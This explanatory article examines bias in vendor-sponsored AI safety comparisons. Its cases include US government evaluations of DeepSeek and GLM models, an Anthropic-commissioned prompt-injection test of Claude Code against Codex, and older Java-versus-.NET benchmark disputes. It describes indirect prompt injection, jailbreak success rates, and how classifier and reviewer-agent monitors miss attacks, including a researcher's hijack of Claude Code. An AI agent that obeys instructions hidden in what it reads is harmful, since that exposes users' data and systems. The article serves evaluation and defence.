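# Conflicts of Interest in Vendor-Sponsored Safety Comparisons of AI Systems

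## What is a sponsored safety comparison, and who has a stake in it?

A safety comparison tests two or more AI systems with the same attacks or dangerous requests to find out which behaves more safely. It counts as sponsored when a party that stands to gain or lose from the result commissions or pays for it. That party is usually an AI company comparing its own product with a rival's, but it can also be a security firm or a government. Customers, regulators and journalists read the results, and few of them have the money or technical access to repeat the tests.

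Two other kinds of test look similar to a safety comparison. The first, a test of a single product, measures how often that product fails or checks whether it meets some standard. A comparison adds a ranking, which depends on how well the tester treated the other products. The second, a capability test, measures how much a system can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models, but that figure doesn't show whether V4 Pro would help a criminal.

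Capability tests and safety tests call for different set-ups. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure capability, because a refusal would otherwise have looked like inability, but left them on for the safety tests.

### The parts of a comparison

The sponsor is the party that commissions or pays for the comparison and has a stake in the result. The tester designs and runs the comparison, whether or not the sponsor pays for it. The tester measures the sponsor's product against a comparator, which can be a rival product, an older version, or people doing the same job. When Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent Claude Code against OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic was the sponsor and Codex was the comparator.

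A threat category is a type of attack or failure that a test covers, such as data theft or harmful advice. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, often cover indirect prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's passwords, and a vulnerable agent would forward them.

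Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. If 12 of 100 attacks work, the rate is 12%, and a lower rate is safer. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents inside a simulated office. It gave the attacker four goals and picked the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran adaptive attacks, which an automated system adjusted to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models it tested (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) but less well than the closed American ones.

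CAISI keeps this benchmark private, so its test cases work as held-out scenarios, which the product's maker has not seen and could not tune against. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test cases.

The last piece is the test harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks and tools and records what it does. A simple harness might give a model a command line and a fixed amount of text to work with. Lambert and Brand (2025) say in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that the harness matters as much as the model on agent tasks. A tester can therefore make a product score much worse by changing only the harness.

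### Who runs the test

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, groups testers by how independent they are of the developer. Developers run first-party tests themselves and hire contractors for second-party tests. Third-party testers have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues see two other advantages in third-party testers: thousands of people outside the companies are willing to test, and their backgrounds are more varied, so they find problems that an in-house team overlooks.

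These groups differ in more than payment. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how long and how deeply an outside tester could examine the model, whether the developer paid, and whether the tester was free to publish the findings. An unpaid tester can still depend on the developer's goodwill, because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research and a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

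The scheme fits a test of one company's model, but in a comparison the same tester can have a different relationship to each product. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on behalf of Anthropic, a competitor. Simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. This is a first-party test of Claude and a rival's test of GLM-5.3.

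The finding may well be right. CAISI had already reported that the predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. But Anthropic chose the techniques and could have hardened Claude against them beforehand, while Z.ai had no advance notice of them.

### What each party stands to gain

A developer has the most obvious interest, which is to come out ahead of a named competitor. A security firm that sells filters or monitoring for AI systems benefits if all the models look weak enough to need protection, whichever one wins. Its bias would probably affect the failure rates much more than the ranking, so a reader who wants only the ranking may not be misled much. Testing firms want to be hired again, and can lean towards a client without being asked.

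Trade bodies also take sides. When DeepSeek's models first drew wide attention, Gizmodo reported that the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which represents large technology companies, emailed reporters about the threat from foreign AI firms. In Gizmodo's view, many of DeepSeek's critics cared more about the company's nationality than about its models' flaws.

Governments have an interest in favouring their home industries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price the market wants. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and poor safety scores for Chinese models strengthen the case for doing so.

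### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It sells no product and appears to be a third party under the California scheme, but its mandate complicates that. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates American and "adversary" systems, acts as industry's main point of contact in government, and works to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

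The best-known comparison from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appeared in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

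Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation industrial policy disguised as security research. He objected that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which also tend to have fewer safeguards, and had relied on private benchmarks that others could not reproduce. Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake too. He also overstates the first point, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. Still, one open model among four provides little evidence of whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. Lambert and Brand's criticism was narrower. They found that CAISI had used a weak harness for a standard software-engineering benchmark, which made DeepSeek's scores far too low, though its scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests roughly matched the company's own.

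Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, raised a sharper technical objection to the May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro. They traced the gap between DeepSeek and the American models to three of the nine benchmarks. CAISI's figures support this. V4 Pro trails Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on those three benchmarks. Of the remaining six, it leads on four and is at most five points behind on the other two. On a rival index from the research group Epoch AI, open models lag closed ones by three to seven months.

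Yet two of the three disputed benchmarks are the ones CAISI describes as held-out and uncontaminated. If a model does well on public tests and poorly on unseen ones, the unseen ones may be the better guide. Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap.

The agency has a fair case. It fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the V4 Pro results, ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding on cost from the year before. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. It shared the work of assessing another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment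 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

For the safety results, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including their outer filters, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters on Z.ai's hosted service. This is the right test for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but it is less informative for customers of the hosted service. CAISI warned that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards.

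Based on this record, CAISI's measurements deserve much more trust than the political statements that accompany them. The government's stake is clearest in the choice of which models to evaluate, since the President's AI Action Plan directs the agency to publish evaluations of Chinese models in particular.

### Why the results matter

Purchasing is one reason vendors have a stake in safety comparisons. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI for USAi, the platform US federal agencies use to adopt AI. Marketing is another reason. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company with a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits.

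Safety comparisons also have a less obvious use in safety frameworks, the policies in which large AI developers tie dangerous capabilities to the protections a model must have. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a clause could let a company relax its protections if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

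The wording varied a good deal. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and that it would then press for US regulation. OpenAI allowed itself an adjustment only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's clause applied to security levels when other public models had similar capabilities and weaker security. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, while Microsoft and Amazon referred more loosely to what other available tools already make possible.

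The reasoning behind these clauses is that strict protections on one model achieve little if an equally capable one is available without them. To apply this reasoning honestly, a company must show that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own protections would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show that a rival's protections are weaker, because developers keep some protections secret, a model's behaviour does not reveal all of them, and companies lack rigorous ways of judging even their own. The third condition fails for any harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad health advice.

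An unfair test of a rival misleads buyers when it is used in marketing. Under these competitor clauses, the sponsor could also use it to justify weaker protections on its own product. If several companies reason the same way, one poor score could lower the standard at all of them.

### Bias without fraud

Fraud means inventing or altering results. Bias is a systematic tilt towards one answer, and it can come from choices that are each defensible and openly stated, so every number in a biased comparison may be true. A sponsor, or a tester who knows what the sponsor hopes for, can influence the outcome at four points: design, conduct, interpretation and publication.

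Designing a comparison involves choosing which rival, which version of it and which threat categories to test. Conducting it involves running the test with a particular harness and settings. The weak harness in CAISI's 2025 evaluation shows how much a score can change at this stage, even with no sign of bad faith.

Interpretation turns scores into claims. In its summary of the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST gave the hijacking result as a ratio of twelve to one, without the two underlying rates. Those rates could be 60% and 5%, which would be alarming, or 1.2% and 0.1%, which most buyers could accept.

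Outsiders see only the results that are published. V4 Pro was roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, but not on several that the company left out. Vendors can also leave out areas where their models do well. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores and published nothing on agent hijacking, but CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most robust of the open-weight models against hijacking.

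## What did the Anthropic-commissioned test of Claude Code and Codex show?

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, with the same 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. In the most similar Codex mode, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cited this test among several when it announced on 7 August that auto mode would replace individual approvals for most subscribers from the following week.

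Anthropic's announcement appears to be the only public account of the test. Trajectory Labs does not seem to have published a report, and OpenAI does not seem to have replied in public. Little public information is available about Trajectory Labs. It probably posted an advert titled *AI Red Teamer*, which sought contractors to attack models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for an unnamed AI security start-up. Outsiders therefore depend on the sponsor for both the description of the test and its results.

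### The permission modes

A coding agent works by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. A permission mode determines which calls run without a person's approval.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each risky call. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these prompts, and that people in a study of 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Auto mode replaces the user with two automatic layers. Probes scan tool outputs for hidden instructions, and a classifier then checks the agent's tool calls and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a third mode, bypassPermissions, which removes these checks.

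Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer that the agent cannot leave without permission. By default, Codex can edit files in its workspace and run local commands there, and it asks a person before going further. OpenAI released an alternative called Auto-review in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second agent takes over the user's job of approving requests to leave the sandbox. In the paper's example from OpenAI's internal use, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review, and the second agent approved 99% of the rest. Full Access mode has no sandbox and no approvals.

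Auto mode is therefore roughly comparable to Auto-review, and bypassPermissions to Full Access. The first pair is not an exact match because Auto-review acts only at the edge of the sandbox. OpenAI keeps human approval as the default in Codex, so the headline comparison set Anthropic's new default against a mode that Codex users have to choose.

### The set-up and the results

Anthropic had not seen the 72 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something that would cause irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model in each mode. It used the newest public versions of both products as of 17 July.

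Anthropic published percentages, but readers can calculate most of the counts. 5.83% of 720 attempts is 42, and 19.03% is 137. The 0.09% figure is an average over Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. If three models faced 720 attempts each, two successes in the 2,160 attempts would produce that figure.

| Product and mode | Model | Check on the agent's actions | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
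|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Probes and a classifier | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Anthropic's latest models | None | Probably 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second agent at the edge of the sandbox | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

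### How much 720 attempts can prove

If none of 720 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance p of succeeding, so the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n.

That calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, but they probably aren't, because the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same task and the same attack. If the ten runs always came out alike, the effective sample would be 72 scenarios, and the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which the attack works would be 3/72, or about 4%. Testing three Claude models instead of one doesn't help much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

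Repeated attempts at the same scenario produce much more similar results in some tests than in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports two tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operated a graphical screen, 0.54% succeeded, but all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. Nearly identical success rates can therefore come from failures spread across scenarios or concentrated in one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't show which pattern the Trajectory Labs scenarios would follow, so a cautious buyer should plan around the 4% bound.

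The same uncertainty affects the gap between the products. Codex's 42 failures in Auto-review mode could come from as few as five scenarios that it failed almost every time, or from 42 that it failed once each. Suppose there were five. If Codex and one of the Claude models were equally vulnerable, each scenario that only one of them failed would be like a coin toss. All five would go the same way about 6% of the time, slightly above the 5% threshold that researchers usually use to rule out chance. With six or more scenarios, the figure drops to 3% or less. The gap is therefore probably real, but a count of failures per scenario would have settled the question.

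The evidence for a gap without safeguards is much stronger. Codex's 137 failures in Full Access mode must involve at least 14 scenarios, while the Claude models' two failures can involve at most two. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What auto mode itself adds

Anthropic presented the result under the heading "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk", but the test provides almost no evidence for that. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in bypassPermissions mode, which had no classifier and no probes. Auto mode could therefore have prevented at most two successful attacks, and a drop from two to zero in more than 2,000 attempts could easily be due to chance.

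The test provides stronger evidence for OpenAI's safeguard than for Anthropic's. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, or about 69%. It had many more attacks to stop because more of them succeeded against the underlying model. Most of the difference between the two products seems to come from how well each company trained its model to ignore hidden instructions, rather than from the permission modes in the headline.

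There is better evidence about auto mode, but it comes from Anthropic's own staff. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios through Claude Cowork, another of its agent products. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, an older model, with step-by-step reasoning on and no safeguards. With auto mode, the rate fell to 0.08%. For Mythos 5 it fell from 29.7% to zero, and for Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. A safeguard's effect is easier to see when the model alone is vulnerable to attack, and these figures suggest that auto mode prevents many attacks in such cases.

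The choice of Claude models also matters. Anthropic wrote that no attack succeeded "against any of our models", but the reported results cover only Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They omit Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which did badly in the browser test without safeguards. Including those two would have tested auto mode much better and made the bypassPermissions figure less flattering.

Another test in the same announcement found more weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which the auto mode classifier would miss. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. But this test measures the classifier directly, unlike the comparison with Codex.

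### Which way the design choices push

The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. This could have biased the comparison for or against Anthropic. Attacks that work on one Claude model seem more likely to work on its successors than on another company's model. But Anthropic also studies how its older models fail and trains newer ones to resist, so Opus 5 may have been trained to resist the kind of attacks that beat Opus 4.7. A second set of attacks, tuned against an older OpenAI model, would have shown which effect was larger. Neither company's current model faced attacks tuned against it, so all four success rates could understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

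The browser is a more serious concern. Trajectory Labs built one browser integration and connected it to both agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into AI systems. This integration replaced the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic ship. Using the same browser is sensible for comparing models because it removes one difference between the products, but it also removes any protections the companies built into their own browser tools. Anthropic acknowledged this and advised reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have.

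The substitute browser put both products at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage may have been greater for Codex. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks an MCP tool call only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. In OpenAI's own browser feature, by contrast, a visit to a new website triggers a review. Depending on how Trajectory Labs labelled its tools, some harmful browser actions may never have reached the reviewer. Anthropic describes auto mode as sending each tool call through its classifier, so a substitute browser would weaken it less.

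Anthropic reported that OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks, where the substitute replaced OpenAI's own software, so the overall 5.83% depends partly on how many of the 72 scenarios involved a browser. Auto-review also performed much better in OpenAI's tests. Trębacz and colleagues reported that it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when they included deletion and tampering. In the Trajectory Labs test, the number of successful attacks with Auto-review was still 31% of the number without it. Those attacks may have been harder than OpenAI's. But if the reviewer never saw some of them, the test measured a fault in how the reviewer was connected more than an error in its judgement.

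Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". Anthropic said it wanted to see Sol with its highest level of reasoning, but this may not have given OpenAI an advantage. In the system card's tests of Opus 4.8, turning reasoning on cut the success rate of coding attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised that of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Turning reasoning on is a bigger change than moving from high to max, and Sol may behave differently from Claude. Nobody can tell from the published results whether the extra effort helped Codex, but one more run of Sol at "high" would have answered the question.

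The comparison probably favours Anthropic because it left out a recent Codex update. The test used Codex version 0.144.5, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which "could change the results". The footnote gives no details, but the update may have been a change of reviewer model. In April, OpenAI's reviewer ran on the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. By 30 July, a dedicated reviewer model had replaced it, according to *The Erdős Escape* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users.

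OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) confirms that Codex was still running the earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August. An improved reviewer could lower the 5.83% figure but not the 19.03%, which comes from a mode with no reviewer. Anthropic could have repeated the 720 Auto-review attempts before publishing but chose to add a warning instead.

A smaller concern is that the system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, a week after the cut-off for choosing product versions. Trajectory Labs must have either had early access to the model or tested it after the cut-off. Early access would be harmless, since the attacks were new to every model. A later test would mean that Anthropic's side included a model newer than the cut-off, while Codex stayed at its July version.

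Anthropic also did not report how many of the legitimate tasks each agent finished, which matters because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an academic comparison with older models, standard indirect injections succeeded in 5 of 30 cases (16.7%) against Claude Code and 7 of 30 (23.3%) against Codex. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of its tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex. Since the security difference was only two attacks, a buyer might well prefer the agent that finished nearly twice as many tasks.

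Readers can raise most of these objections only because Anthropic disclosed the facts behind them. It named the tester and said it had commissioned the work. It gave the version numbers, the number of scenarios and repeats, the model used for tuning, both reasoning settings and the limits of the shared browser. It mentioned the Codex update and published the 0.09% figure, which weakens its own claim about auto mode. It also reported actual rates, whereas NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation gave only a ratio. Calling the evaluation "independent" was less careful, since Anthropic commissioned it and chose how to present it. The scenarios, the results for each one and the terms of the contract remain private.

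### Whether other tests agree

Another benchmark, which tests indirect prompt injection, supports the ranking. The security firm Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government testing institutes and several model developers. Its 1,130 attacks were chosen because they worked on many different models, so they are less tied to one company's products than the Trajectory Labs set. In results that Anthropic published, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. When the attacker had fifteen attempts, the rates were 20.0% and 2.0%. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

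OpenAI's own tests of its model produced similar figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol in tests that OpenAI added to its system card on 3 August. The attacks and settings differ, so subtracting one company's rate from another's would be meaningless. But because OpenAI itself found a rate of a few per cent, it is hard to argue that Trajectory Labs created Sol's weakness by testing it unfairly.

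Together, these results make it likely that Anthropic's newest models were harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The size of the difference is much less certain, especially for a customer who uses Codex with OpenAI's own browser tools and the updated reviewer.

### The reception and a later attack

The day after the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed auto mode as an improvement on asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He was more doubtful about prompt injection. He thought Anthropic was "making big claims" about it and wanted "more independent confirmation". He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack through a malicious software package disguised as a routine part of a project.

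Some Anthropic employees had made claims that went well beyond the evidence. Willison quoted Cat Wu, who had said at a conference in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", using Willison's term for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The announcement was more restrained. It said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users still review high-stakes changes.

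Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tested it with Opus 5 in auto mode, in sets of five runs. Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. By his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature that relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". OpenAI describes Auto-review in similar terms.

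The 0% and 80% figures can both be correct because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of a fixed set of 72 attacks. Rehberger measured how often one attack works after a skilled person has designed it for this product. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's attack was not among the 72.

A set of 72 attack designs can easily miss attacks that work reliably. If one in every hundred possible designs beat auto mode, a random selection of 72 would include none of the successful ones about 48% of the time (0.99^72). The tester would then report a success rate of zero, even though an attacker who kept searching would need to find only one design that works.

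The two results may involve different categories of threat. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated Rehberger's attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. On that view, even a perfect score on indirect prompt injection would not measure resistance to this attack. The distinction matters less to customers, because the attacker's code runs on their computers either way.

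Rehberger's own numbers are also rough. He described them as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Four successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 28% to over 99%, though even 28% would be alarming for a default setting. The reported runs involved only Claude Code, so they are no evidence that Codex would have resisted a similar attack.

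## How does the choice and set-up of the rival shape the result?

A sponsor can win a comparison without improving its own product by testing it against a weakened rival. In sponsored drug trials, this can mean giving the competing drug at too low a dose. There are at least six ways to weaken a rival in a software comparison, and most can also happen by accident.

| Weakness in the comparator | Why it matters | What a reader can check |
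|---|---|---|
| A mock rival, which the sponsor or tester built to stand in for the real product | The score depends on the builder's skill and effort | Who built it, whether the code is public, and whether the rival's maker reviewed it |
| A bare model in place of a full product | It lacks the filters and checks that customers get | Whether the test names a product and mode that customers can use, or only a model |
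| An old version | It lacks recent fixes | The version number and test date, set against the rival's release notes |
| Poor settings | The rival performs below its best | The full settings for both sides, and who chose them |
| Missing safeguards | The tester switched off or replaced some of the product's protections | Which protections were on, and which ones the maker ships by default |
| An unnamed "vendor A" | Nobody outside can repeat the test, and the vendor can't object | Whether the sponsor will name the rival privately; if not, the ranking is of little use |

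A tester can also check several of these rows at once by running the rival on a standard test and seeing whether it reproduces its maker's published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the rival scores well below that, either the set-up is poor or the maker inflated its figure, and a reader would want to know which before trusting the safety results.

### How a missing safeguard can reverse a ranking

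AI products often have several layers of protection, and an attack has to get past all of them. Imagine a rival whose model lets through 20% of attacks. A checker then reviews the model's actions and stops 70% of those attacks, leaving 6%. A guard built into the browser stops half of the rest, leaving 3%:

20% × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 3%

The sponsor's full product lets through 4%.

| What the tester runs for the rival | Rival | Sponsor's full product | Safer product |
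|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 20% | 4% | Sponsor's |
| The model and the checker | 6% | 4% | Sponsor's |
| The full product | 3% | 4% | Rival's |

Every number in the table is accurate, but the ranking depends on whether the rival is tested with its browser guard. The sponsor's product looks five times safer than the bare model but less safe than the full product. The rival ranks ahead only if the guard stops more than a third of the attacks that reach it.

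The calculation works only if the guard's 50% refers to attacks that have already got past the checker. Suppose the rival's maker had instead measured the guard separately and found that it stops half of all the attacks that get past the model. If the checker also stops those same attacks, the guard adds nothing and 6% still get through, but if the guard catches everything the checker misses, none do. Multiplying separately published figures is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole product.

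When Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, it left out OpenAI's browser protections. Including them is unlikely to have changed the ranking, because they would have had to stop more than 98% of the attacks that got past Auto-review just to match the Claude models running without any checks.

### Pet Store, a rival written by the tester

The software industry argued about mock rivals long before AI agents existed. Sun Microsystems wrote Pet Store, a small online shop, to teach programmers how to use J2EE, its standard for business software in Java. Microsoft then wrote its own Pet Store for .NET, its competing platform, and designed it for speed. An early comparison of Microsoft's program with Sun's teaching example gave .NET a tenfold advantage, which a Sun spokesman quoted in The Register's *Pet vs Pet* (2002) called "widely repudiated".

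In October 2002 The Middleware Company, a Java training and consulting firm, published a test it intended to be fairer. Two of its experts rewrote the Java version, making it roughly 17 times faster than Sun's original, according to Dyck (2002) in *There Aint No Business Like Benchmarking*. They ran it on two unnamed application servers, the commercial products that host such programs. Even on the faster of the two, the Java version ran at half the speed of .NET.

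The application servers were real products, but the Java program running on them was the testing firm's own work. Barnett (2002), in *A nasty wake-up call for J2EE*, noted that Microsoft had helped the firm a lot with the .NET version, while the vendors of the Java servers, presumably BEA and IBM, took no part. He called the benchmark "tainted" but also told Java's supporters to take the result seriously because J2EE was too slow and too complicated.

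Accounts of who paid differ. Rickard Öberg, a Java programmer who obtained an internal Microsoft memo, said that Microsoft had started the project, provided a test lab and reimbursed travel. The Register's *Java pet store hit ‘planned by MS’* (2002) reported his criticisms but added that The Middleware Company had received no money directly from Microsoft. Dyck (2003), in *Benchmarks Wanted*, wrote that Microsoft had funded the test. These accounts are compatible if a lab and travel count as funding. The study itself apparently didn't say whether Microsoft had paid; cjohan (2002) complained about the omission in *The Middleware Co. J2EE vs .NET benchmark*, a post on a Java forum.

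Programmers soon found faults in the Java version, and Dyck singled out two. It did less caching than the .NET program, where caching means keeping data in memory to avoid asking the database for it again. It also used an outdated method of saving data, in which programmers write the code themselves instead of leaving the job to the server. In one part of the test, the Java program ran on an older version of Java's runtime software because it wouldn't work with the newer one, which the testers themselves said was 50% faster.

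The Middleware Company probably did not want Java to lose, since its business depended on Java. Microsoft later quoted the firm as saying that its team had worked 100-hour weeks for four months and was "trying very hard to make J2EE win". Williams and Miller reproduce the quotation in a published debate between Sun and Microsoft staff. Williams, who wrote Sun's side, was unimpressed. But even a sincere effort leaves a mock rival's score uncertain. The Java program's speed had already varied by a factor of 17 depending on who wrote it, so a twofold gap is weak evidence about the platforms.

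The study put the cost of a Java system at $84,990 and a .NET system at $36,990, but it didn't name the application servers the testers had used. Sun's spokesman objected that Sun bundled its own application server free with its operating system. Without the names, readers couldn't judge whether $84,990 was a typical price or an expensive choice.

The Middleware Company published its code and settings, which let outsiders find the faults. It then planned a retest, and from February 2003 a group of outside experts helped it write a specification for the program. The specification fixed what the program had to do, how the database was laid out, and which data either side could cache and for how long, but left the programming language open. Such a specification lets a rival's own engineers write the best version they can, so nobody else has to build a mock rival.

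Another Microsoft-commissioned study by the same firm had the same problem. InternetNews' *NET, WebSphere Go Head-to-Head in Study* reported that two teams of three developers built the same business application, one with .NET and the other with IBM's WebSphere. The .NET tools came out "significantly better". InternetNews described the teams as similarly skilled, but IBM, quoted in Coding Horror's *Rebuttal Rebuttal*, said the study had timed "three relatively inexperienced WebSphere developers". Publishing the developers' experience would have helped readers judge whether the teams were evenly matched, and letting IBM choose the WebSphere developers would have removed the objection.

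A sponsor can also test an unusual version of its own technology. In Sun's *WS Test 1 0*, Java beat .NET in every case. Microsoft's *Benchmark response* pointed out that Sun had run Java on Tomcat, a lightweight server that lacked some core J2EE features, instead of a major commercial product. The result was therefore of little use to buyers planning to use IBM's or BEA's server.

### Mindcraft, a rival with poor settings

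In March 1999 a small testing firm, Mindcraft, compared Microsoft's Windows NT with the free operating system Linux on the same four-processor Dell server. Mindcraft's *A File and Web Server Comparison* (1999) reported that NT was 2.5 times faster at serving files and 3.7 times faster at serving web pages. Microsoft paid for the work. Mindcraft disclosed this towards the end of its report, but Microsoft left it out of its South African press release and called the research independent.

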